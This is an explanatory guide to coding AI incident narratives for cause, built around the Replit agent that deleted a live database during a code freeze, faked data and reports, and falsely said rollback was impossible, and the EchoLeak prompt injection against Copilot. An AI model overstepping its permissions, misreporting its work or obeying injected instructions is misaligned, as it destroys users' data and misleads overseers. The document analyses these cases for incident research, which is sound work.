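# How to code free-text AI incident reports so that causes can be learned from them

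## What AI incident reports are and what coding them means

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm. For example, a robotaxi drives into a flooded road, a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up, or a coding agent wipes a company's database. Outsiders learn of incidents mostly from free text, such as news stories, users' complaints, researchers' write-ups and short filings to regulators. The free-text account of an incident is its narrative. A careful reader can learn a lot from one narrative, but comparing a thousand of them, or counting how often a cause recurs, requires first turning the prose into fixed fields.

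To researchers, coding an incident report means reading the narrative and assigning it values from a fixed list, following written rules. The term has nothing to do with programming here. The list of categories and the relations between them form the taxonomy. The rules form the codebook, which states when each category applies and how to handle borderline cases. For example, if a taxonomy includes "data loss" as a type of harm, the codebook has to settle whether data that its owner got back a day later counts. Without a codebook, two coders using the same taxonomy may well decide this differently.

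People usually code incident reports to learn about causes, and an incident rarely has just one. So coders look for contributing factors, meaning conditions or actions that made the incident more likely or worse without being its sole cause.

Two further terms cover events in which nobody was harmed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) defines a hazard as a circumstance or event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Collections differ in which of these they include. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define an incident by harm that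 has already happened, while other definitions also include near misses.

### Where the narratives come from

Most public research on AI incidents draws on collections of news. Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) gather reports, largely from the press, and group them into numbered incidents. The AIID said it held over 5,000 reports in January 2026, and its numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), software collects news articles and generates the summary and classification of each event. AIM held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is manually curated and includes public controversies as well as incidents.

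AIM's total is more than ten times the AIID's, but this doesn't mean AIM has found that much more harm, because its total includes hazards and the software applies that label broadly. For example, the hazards it logged for 10 November 2026 include a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

News stories usually lack technical detail. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AIID, write that reports of self-driving car accidents often contain no technical information that would distinguish one failure from another. What a news collection contains also depends on who contributes to it and where they look. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) warned that the AIID's submitters came largely from the English-speaking world. Five years later Atherton, one of the AIID's editors, attributed a cluster of incidents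 from Kosovo to having gone looking for them.

Users and researchers also write narratives, and the AIID and AIAAIC accept submissions from anyone. Users know what they asked for, what they saw and what they lost, but they seldom know which version of the model was running or what permissions it had. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on helping people without technical knowledge to report. Researchers' disclosures tend to explain the mechanism at length but often involve no victim.

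*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of that second gap. It catalogues 487 agent-related events from 17 kinds of source channel and codes separately whether each involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. Only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved realized harm, compared with 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. One demonstration involved a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper that described it used the phrase "real-world exploit", but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer, so they coded it as having no realized harm.

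Some laws now require companies to report incidents, but generally only above some threshold of harm or risk. Early reports can also contain little about the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies use the European Commission's form to describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the definitive root cause later in a final report.

Developers' internal records are potentially the richest source. They can include logs of prompts and of the agent's actions, changes to its permissions, and records of who approved what. Outsiders can rarely read them. They also have gaps, because a company monitors its own systems and may miss harm spread thinly among people elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

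### The Replit database deletion

One event from July 2025 will serve as the running example, because several parties described it and their descriptions do not quite match.

Replit is a platform on which users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it, a practice known as "vibe coding". Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, posted about the experience of trying it out. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the posts in order. On 12 July Lemkin was impressed, and on 17 July called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Lemkin then reported that it had deleted the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr later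 said the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The deletion happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. When they discussed recovery, the agent said that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

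Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced. He confirmed that the agent, while "in development", had deleted production data. He called this unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. On 1 August Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation, and introduced a database display that made development and production data easier to tell apart. According to Replit's current documentation, development work on a published app no longer directly modifies live data.

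A coder can rely on the report of the deletion, since the customer and the vendor both confirm it and the vendor had reason to deny it. The most useful fact about its cause is nearly as certain. SaaStr states that the preview and development versions of the app shared one database with the live version, so an agent working on a draft could destroy real records. Masad's wording and the repair are both consistent with this. The agent's statement about rollback was false, as Lemkin's recovery showed. The Stack found that Replit's own quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes, and SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation at the time.

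The available accounts don't establish why the agent issued the destructive command. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries", and SaaStr repeats the word "panicked" in quotation marks, but this explanation comes only from the agent's own output. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked the agent whether it deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, so his question already contained the accusation. A language model will answer a question like that with a fluent confession whether or not the confession describes what led to the command. A session log might show the reason, but Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies cannot, so the sensible code for it is "not stated", which coders keep separate from "absent".

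The freeze is hard to code because the sources describe it differently. Fortune presents it as a protective measure that was in place when the agent violated it. SaaStr's account describes a true freeze as impossible to enforce on Replit, and Lemkin wrote the same on 20 July after a further violation. This suggests that the freeze consisted only of instructions typed to the agent, with no lock to enforce them. Depending on the source, a coder would record either a failed safeguard or a missing one, and each would call for a different repair.

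Some smaller details are also uncertain. Lemkin said he told the agent something eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects this with the freeze, but The Register places the remark right after a passage about a database of 4,000 fictional people. The AIID dates the event to 18 July, the day Lemkin posted about it, but one of those posts describes a deletion "between my last session and now", so the hour and perhaps the day of the command are uncertain.

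The accounts differ most on what happened to the data. AIM's entry, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists "permanent data loss" among the reasons for classing the event as an incident. That is wrong if Lemkin's account is right. According to the same entry, the agent fabricated data to hide the deletion, but in The Register's sequence Lemkin complains about the fake data first. Anyone coding from AIM's summary alone would get the severity wrong and probably the order of events too.

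### What happened, what harm followed, and why

A code can answer any of these questions, and much confusion comes from using the answer to one as the answer to another. The statement that an agent deleted a production database during a freeze describes what happened. The harm was the temporary loss of about 2,400 records, plus the time and worry of getting them back. The causes include the shared database, the unenforceable freeze and whatever prompted the command. The agent's false statement about rollback belongs under a different question. It cannot have caused the deletion, but it may have made the consequences worse, since SaaStr writes that it nearly prevented the recovery.

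A correct code may reveal little about an incident's cause. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1152* has machine-assigned codes from a taxonomy developed at MIT. They list the responsible entity as the AI, the outcome as unintentional, the timing as after deployment, and the category as "lack of capability or robustness". Even if all of these are correct, they don't show that drafts and live data shared a database, which is the fact an engineer would most want to know.

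Harm codes have a similar limit, because different failures can lead to the same harm. The AIID's editors link the Replit event to one in which Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. In November 2026, AIM logged a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task; the professor later recovered the files. The three events look alike under a heading such as "loss of data". Whether they share a cause depends on what each system could access and what it was doing at the time, and a harm code records neither. McGregor argued that the AIID should host several taxonomies because reasonable people will classify the same incident differently, and they do so at least partly because they are answering different questions.

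### Studying one event and comparing many

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish two uses of incident data, which require different kinds of text. One is the causal study of a single event, which reconstructs what happened and why, and needs a detailed account. For the Replit deletion, an investigator would want the commands in order, the text in the agent's context when it issued them, its database permissions, and the history of the decision to let drafts and live data share a database. Ezell and colleagues' framework for agent incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues summarize, takes this approach. It looks for the causes of a failure in the system's training, its surroundings (such as the tools it could use), and errors such as misreading a request, and it specifies the logs an investigator needs to tell which of these applied. Such a study can pursue unusual details because its findings don't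 have to be comparable with those from other cases.

Comparing many events requires much less information about each one, but the same information about all of them. Suppose the question is how often agents that destroyed data had write access to live systems when their task did not require it. Coders then have to apply the same rule to every narrative and record "yes", "no" or "not stated". If most narratives are coded "not stated", the comparison depends on the minority that mention access, and those may well describe the cases that the best reporters covered. Coders who record "no" when a narrative doesn't mention access make the problem worse, because events reported in little detail then count as evidence that the agent had no unnecessary access.

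Close reading and coding depend on each other. People think to add a field for shared databases to a coding scheme only after reading a case like Lemkin's closely. They then have to code many other reports to find out whether shared databases are common among agent failures or were peculiar to one platform in one summer.

The coder first records what each narrative establishes and who the source is, marking anything missing as "not stated". Next, the coder decides what belongs to a single incident. For example, the five news reports the AIID holds on Lemkin's database describe one incident, but the coder must decide whether it includes the second violation of the freeze on 20 July. The coder then categorizes the incident by the rules of a codebook. A second coder works through the same narratives without seeing the first one's answers, to test whether the rules produce agreement. Coding at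 scale, with a language model or a larger team, is worthwhile only if they do. Interpretation comes last and depends on all the earlier steps. A count of agents that "panicked", for instance, would be worthless even if the coders had applied the label consistently.

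## What a report must record before its cause can be coded

No account of the Replit deletion establishes why the agent issued the destructive command. Nothing in the accounts favors a misread instruction over, say, a confusing response from the database, so a longer list of causes would not help. A coder who picked one anyway would be guessing, and readers of the final count could not distinguish that guess from causes supported by reports.

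Incidents that already have a causal code can have the same gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AIID's entry attributes this to "distributional bias" (roughly, skewed training data), a label that coders chose from public information. They would need the developer's records to find out whether the bias came from poor instructions to the people who rated the model's answers. As of September 2024, the core fields of the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository also did not include the cause, severity or software version, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

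### Three kinds of factor behind an agent's failure

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for AI agents, which act through tools such as a browser or a database. They treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's input and passes its output to tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI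 could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem.

Contextual factors are specific to the incident. The user's request may be vague, or may conflict with the system prompt. A tool may fail, or may give the agent more power than the task needs. The agent's information may be missing, wrong or hostile, as in a prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the agent follows as an instruction.

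Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task, at any of four steps. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a web application:

- **Observation:** it overlooks an existing part of the code and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misses that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly, so it never writes the code for that.
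- **Decision:** it builds its own form for card details, although a safer ready-made one is available.
- **Action:** it writes the code without proper error handling.

These terms describe visible flaws in output and behavior, and Ezell and colleagues stress that they do not imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors give rise to the errors, which come last in the causal chain. A coder who records only that "the agent misunderstood" therefore omits the factors that made the misunderstanding likely.

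Some facts fit both the system and context categories. Replit's shared database was a system factor because it was part of the platform's design, and a contextual factor because it gave the agent more access than a draft required. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best points to a repair, or both. That works for an investigator with one case, but two coders could follow the advice and still put the same fact in different categories, so anyone who wants to count these factors needs a firmer rule.

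### Which evidence tests which factor

Ezell and colleagues also link each kind of factor to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. The table summarizes their scheme.

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts, and outside content the agent read | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
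| Reasoning traces, responses and actions, with timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and artifacts such as scaffolding code | Yes | No | No |
| Tool versions, permitted actions, access requirements, state and errors | No | Yes | No |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for rerunning the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column has the fewest entries. To test whether the agent misunderstood a request, a coder needs both the user's prompt and a record of what the agent did in response. News stories sometimes include a few of the agent's replies, but almost never the full sequence of its actions. So a coder working from news stories can often say something about context, less about the system, and very little about the agent's error.

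Reasoning traces, the text that a model generates while working toward an answer or an action, can be useful evidence of cause because they may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the output, and a finding that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behavior. A trace is still better evidence than the Replit agent's later statement that it had "panicked".

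Change logs help investigators judge whether a recent update introduced the problem. Permissions also matter because they limit what an error can do. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. In a case like that, the user may know better than the developer which accounts and permissions the agent had, so a form that only the developer fills in could miss them.

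### How little the public record of EchoLeak settles

In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, mentioned earlier, hidden instructions in an email worked without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public information about the attack.

The context is the clearest part. An attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot had access to, though public sources don't make clear what such a message had to contain. On the system side, the attack's success shows that Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the data from leaving. Because the scaffolding's design is not public, outsiders can't tell whether Copilot had no suitable filter or had one that failed.

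The model's own error is the least certain. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have distinguished them and followed the hidden commands anyway, which would be an error of decision. Both errors would lead to the same leak but might well need different repairs.

Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, and the reasoning traces, to settle these points. Investigators would also need the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defenses and for the patch. Without that documentation and those change logs, outsiders know that Microsoft addressed this exploit but can't judge how much of the underlying weakness remains.

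EchoLeak is well documented, with a technical write-up by its discoverers and confirmation from the vendor. A careful coder could enter prompt injection as a contextual factor and inadequate filtering as a system factor, but would have to enter "not stated" for the cognitive error and for why the filtering was inadequate. Most news narratives will support fewer codes.

### Which events the definitions cover

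Reporting schemes could collect some of the missing evidence, but only for the events they cover. The OECD's definition is broad. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
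- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar but stricter list. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible.

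California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, covers a narrower set of events. Sidhu and colleagues summarize its definition of a "critical safety incident" as tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

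The fourth kind requires no realized harm, but it does require a finding about the cause. To know that an event qualifies, the developer must first conclude that the model used deceptive techniques and rule out that it did so in an evaluation designed to elicit them. The developer needs action logs and reasoning traces to make such judgments.

The loss of Lemkin's records counts as harm to property under the OECD's definition. But neither law would have required a report about it, because nobody was hurt, the data came back, and a coding agent is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. For failures of this size, incident coders will still depend on customers who post about them.

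### What the forms ask about causes

| Framework | What the reporter gives about the cause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's 29 criteria | How the system relates to the incident (mandatory list); optional boxes for misuse, training data, the model and interacting systems; optional steps to reproduce | Voluntary |
| European Commission's form for high-risk systems | What went wrong and likely causality, in one text box; root causes in the final report | Published as a draft; high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
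| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (third draft) | Chain of events; root cause analysis, including the outputs involved and what contributed to them | Underlying duty applies since August 2025 |
| CSET's proposed components | Technical data, including model and system cards; surrounding context | Proposal |
| California's SB 53 | A short description and the reasons the event qualifies; no separate field for cause | In force since January 2026 |

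The OECD's framework has the most categories. Perset and colleagues started from 88 candidate criteria in four existing schemes, kept 29, and made seven mandatory. One of the seven is how the system relates to the incident, for which the reporter can select direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, or failure to comply with legal frameworks, and can add others.

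For the Replit incident, a reporter could fairly tick both "direct cause", since the agent ran the command, and "human error", since people had set up drafts to share the live database. Neither tick would record that the database was shared. The list also puts a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis in the same category as someone who deliberately uses a system to spy on people. Readers can tell these cases apart from the accompanying text, but not from a count of the category.

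The optional boxes are also ambiguous when left empty. A reporter ticks one if, for example, the incident is linked to training data, and then explains how. An empty box could mean that training data played no part, that the reporter doesn't know, or that the reporter skipped the question, so a coder has to treat all three as "not stated". The system's name and version are optional too, and no criterion covers the agent's permissions. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may want to gather more information about causes from people with privileged access.

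The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), leaves more to the writer. It has a single box for what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality". It has separate fields for the serial number, the lot number and the software and firmware versions, which suit a manufactured product better than an agent whose prompts and tools change daily. Submitting the form is not an admission that the report is accurate or that the system contributed to the incident, so coders should record the stated cause as the company's claim.

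The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Sidhu and colleagues list a separate Commission template. The accompanying code of practice covers causes in more detail than the high-risk form does. Its third draft, as Ezell and colleagues quote it, committed signatories to report the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it, together with a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues object that the EU had not described how to conduct this analysis or what information to use. Without that guidance, two companies could both comply but produce analyses that can't be compared.

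The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has proposed standard components for a mandatory US-style reporting regime. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) would apply them to near misses as well as incidents, and intend them to inform voluntary and citizen reports too. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the proposal includes system cards, model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe a model and its data. These documents can help test system factors, but they were written before the incident, so they contain nothing about what the agent read or did during it.

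### When the EU's high-risk reports will start

The European Commission published its draft form and guidance in September 2025, when it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

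It is unclear whether this also postpones incident reporting. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which delays three sections of one chapter. Article 73, which sets the reporting duty, is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives its date as 2 August 2026. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when legislators had just agreed on the delay, listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties. This suggests that coders will not get a steady supply of these reports before December 2027.

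Even then, there may be few reports at first. The rules will mostly not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to a different body, the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Outsiders may see little of what is reported. Ezell and colleagues expect that investigations involving confidential data will remain restricted to parties such as regulators.

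The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025 and is not part of the postponement. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

### Open text or fixed fields

Perset and colleagues favor predefined answers because they make reports consistent and comparable. A list also reminds reporters of causes they might not have considered. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may yield uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. For example, a reporter asked what went wrong could write only "The AI malfunctioned," which doesn't identify a cause.

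Fixed fields require the reporter to choose a cause, often before anyone has investigated, and they cover only the causes that the designers foresaw. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of a few years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

Coders can go back to open text with new questions, an advantage that seems decisive for learning about causes. If researchers start to suspect that shared databases are a common problem, they can search old narratives for them, whereas an old tick beside "system issue" doesn't show whether a shared database was involved. Forms therefore need both open text and checkboxes, and the order matters. In the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the reporter first describes what the system did or failed to do, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations. Suspected factors come later, in a text field and a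 checklist that includes "unknown". The template has no field for the evidence behind each suspected factor, so a coder can't tell which factors are supported by evidence and which are guesses.

### A short first report or a full one

How long a report should be depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among the seven dimensions of its framework. A short notice is enough for an authority that only wants to decide which events to investigate, but an authority that wants to compare causes needs the same facts in every report.

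The main argument for a short first report is that companies have little time to file it. Under the AI Act a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days otherwise. SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few companies will have found the root cause by then, so most would have to guess if the form required one. Long forms also make more work for the people who file them and the officials who read them.

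But a follow-up may never come, and some facts disappear while everyone waits for it. Ezell and colleagues want even the initial report to include the exact model and system version and basic facts about the tools. These details are quick to note at the time but may be impossible to recover after an update. A session identifier is also useful. For instance, when users of OpenAI's products include a conversation ID in a complaint, the company can find the matching logs. A short report with a version, a time and a session identifier is more useful to a later investigator than a long one without them.

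### Keeping logs or protecting privacy

A session identifier helps only while the log still exists. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no data stored by default. Under such an agreement, the evidence for most causal codes may never exist outside the customer's own systems.

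The retention period for logs starts at the conversation, but the legal deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. These are hours apart for a deleted database, but if an agent has been giving slightly wrong financial advice, the first complaint could easily arrive after the logs are gone.

Keeping complete logs is risky because they contain whatever people typed, including medical, financial and commercial secrets, and every stored copy can leak. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, and they conclude that traceability and privacy can't both be maximized.

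As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. The default would be longer for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or do other risky work. The incident report would include only redacted or non-sensitive extracts, and investigators could request the rest. This seems reasonable for harms that people notice quickly. It works less well for harms that emerge slowly outside those risky settings, because the period expires before anyone knows to extend it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that rule has also been postponed.

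### A minimal field list

A short list of fields should keep every field needed to code a cause or check it. The list below separates behavior from explanation, as the template by Sidhu and colleagues does, and takes versions, tools, permissions and logs from Ezell and colleagues. It adds the basis for each entry. A reporter who looked for a fact and could not find it should write "unknown" instead of "not stated", so that the next investigator knows someone looked.

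| Field | Entry for the Replit event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting | Customer, vendor's chief executive, press | Public posts and articles |
| Date | 18 July 2025, estimated | Date of the customer's posts |
| System and exact version | Replit's AI agent; version not stated | Customer and vendor |
| Task and instructions | Building software from plain-language requests; told to change nothing; full prompts not stated | Customer |
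| What the system did | Deleted the production database; later stated wrongly that rollback was impossible | Customer; vendor confirms the deletion |
| Tools and permissions | Could alter live data from a draft; other permissions not stated | Customer; vendor's repair is consistent |
| Safeguards | Typed instruction to freeze changes; accounts conflict on whether this was a real safeguard | Customer and press |
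| What the agent read just before | Not stated | Only the agent's own later mention of empty queries |
| Recent changes to the system | Not stated | None |
| Session log and reasoning trace | Not stated whether anyone kept them | None |
| Harm | About 2,400 records lost temporarily, then recovered | Customer |
| Suspected factors | Shared database, well supported; no enforceable freeze, probable; reason for the command not stated | As above |
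| Repairs | Development work separated from live data | Vendor |

The three rows with no usable entry bear most directly on the agent's error, so a coder must leave observation, understanding, decision and action as "not stated" for this event, however finely a taxonomy divides them. The coder can still record the shared database without seeing a log.

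## Deciding what counts as one incident

A field list like the one above describes a single incident, so someone first has to decide what counts as one. Even in the Replit case, coders could treat the second violation of the freeze as part of the same incident, as a separate incident, or as no incident. Choices like this determine the denominator of every percentage that coders later publish.

### Which events to let in

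AIID editors follow the written rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which were revised in October. An incident must be a specific event in which an AI system helped to produce harm or near harm. To test causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) includes a case that shows why this test is needed. A headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Anyone coding from the headline alone would have grouped this case with the deletion of Lemkin's database.

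Near harm, the AIID's term for a near miss, requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, editors record near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

Editors normally file a demonstration that harmed nobody as an "issue", the AIID's term for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. EchoLeak would be an issue under these rules, but Kumar and colleagues gave it a full record in their registry. Either treatment works as long as people reading the incident total know which one the coders used.

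The AIID added a second category, "issues", because reports that failed its incident criteria were accumulating. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, none of which documented a known misidentification. Without the second category, editors had to stretch the meaning of "incident" or leave the reports out.

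### The case for and against near misses

When a self-driving car runs a red light, whether it hits anyone depends on who is crossing. The fault in the car may be the same either way. Near misses therefore give coders more cases of the same causes, and they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. They also show what prevented the harm, which helps people design safeguards. Aviation and several other industries collect reports of near misses for these reasons.

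The main practical objection is that each new record takes an editor's time and leads to further investigation and classification, as McGregor and colleagues point out. Noise is also a problem, because attackers probe systems constantly and most attempts fail. Atherton and McGregor count a failed attack as near harm only if a real target came credibly close to being harmed, and they warn editors not to record every blocked probe.

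The boundary is also unclear because "could have caused harm" is a claim about something that didn't happen. The AIID's test helps but doesn't settle every case. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission to delete a database and the user clicks "no". The confirmation prompt is a built-in safeguard, but the user is outside the system, so two careful coders could disagree about whether this counts as an incident. A codebook for agents needs a rule for such cases. The test also excludes cases in which built-in safeguards worked, which a designer might most want to study.

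Public sources contain few near misses. Of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, only 5 caused no harm, presumably because people seldom write about failures that did no harm. Near misses will therefore add many events only if coders have internal logs or a channel through which people report them. A coder working from news should still include any near misses they find, in a separate category so that others can exclude them from a count.

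### When several reports describe one event

The AI Incident Database (AIID) treats a report as evidence and an incident as the editors' account of what happened. Editors add a new source about the same event to the existing incident, even if it reports more victims or corrects figures. They also don't create a new incident for a later lawsuit, recall or apology. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, Atherton and McGregor count one incident.

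The same problem arises between databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) starts with 3,754 records before removing duplicates, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from AIID. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two databases with AIM. They removed hazards, merged records of the same event and kept 9,001 incidents from 2016 onward, 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM.

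When Allmendinger and colleagues were unsure whether two records described the same incident, they kept both, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. This is sensible for an archive, where someone can merge the duplicates later, but less safe for counting incidents. Famous events generate the most records and so the most chances of a missed merge, so leftover duplicates probably exaggerate how common the causes of those events are.

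Some events also have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. The AIID records the scandal as one incident, though each family's case could reasonably count as a separate one.

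Anyone counting incidents by year still has to choose a date for each one. AIID editors prefer the date of the event, then the date of the earliest harm, and use a publication date only as a last resort. But of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings, 865 had only the date under which a database listed them.

### When the same failure keeps happening

If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies people every day, a separate record for each error would soon overwhelm the editors. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the incident variant, an event that shares the causative factors and intelligent systems of a known incident and produces similar harms. Each variant gets a number appended to the incident's number, so people can still cite it individually.

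All three conditions have to hold. The Gemini CLI deletion resembles Lemkin's case but involved a different system, so it can only be a related incident. The second violation of Lemkin's freeze involved the same system and perhaps the same cause. But none of the accounts describes a separate loss, so the violation fits best as a later detail of the original incident.

Judging whether two events share a cause requires information that reports often lack. Paeth and colleagues contrast a Tesla that braked unexpectedly on a highway with one that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which are different failures in the same make of car. But some investigations cover a group of crashes without distinguishing them, such as the AIID incident that consists of a US regulator's investigation of Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. When the system is unknown or the mechanism differs,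 the current guide recommends linking the events as related instead of calling one a variant.

Editors can also make an exception and give a repeat its own incident if merging it with an earlier one would hide a distinct place, actor or official response. A disinformation campaign can have one record for the whole operation and another for a single well-documented deepfake within it. This helps people find cases, but it means the number of AIID incidents doesn't equal the number of separate events.

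The treatment of harms spread across society seems to have changed. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID indexes such cases as incidents. One example was YouTube's algorithm reportedly recommending election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Under the 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events counts as an issue rather than an incident. Anyone comparing the two years would have to check whether the new rule caused any fall in such incidents.

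### How AIM lets in composite stories

AIM uses software to make these decisions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry first groups articles that seem to cover the same event. Language models then label each group, and each article, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the article labels differ from the group's label, the most common article label is used. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new group belongs with any of them.

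AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after an accident may therefore be counted as a second incident, a mistake that the AIID's rule prevents.

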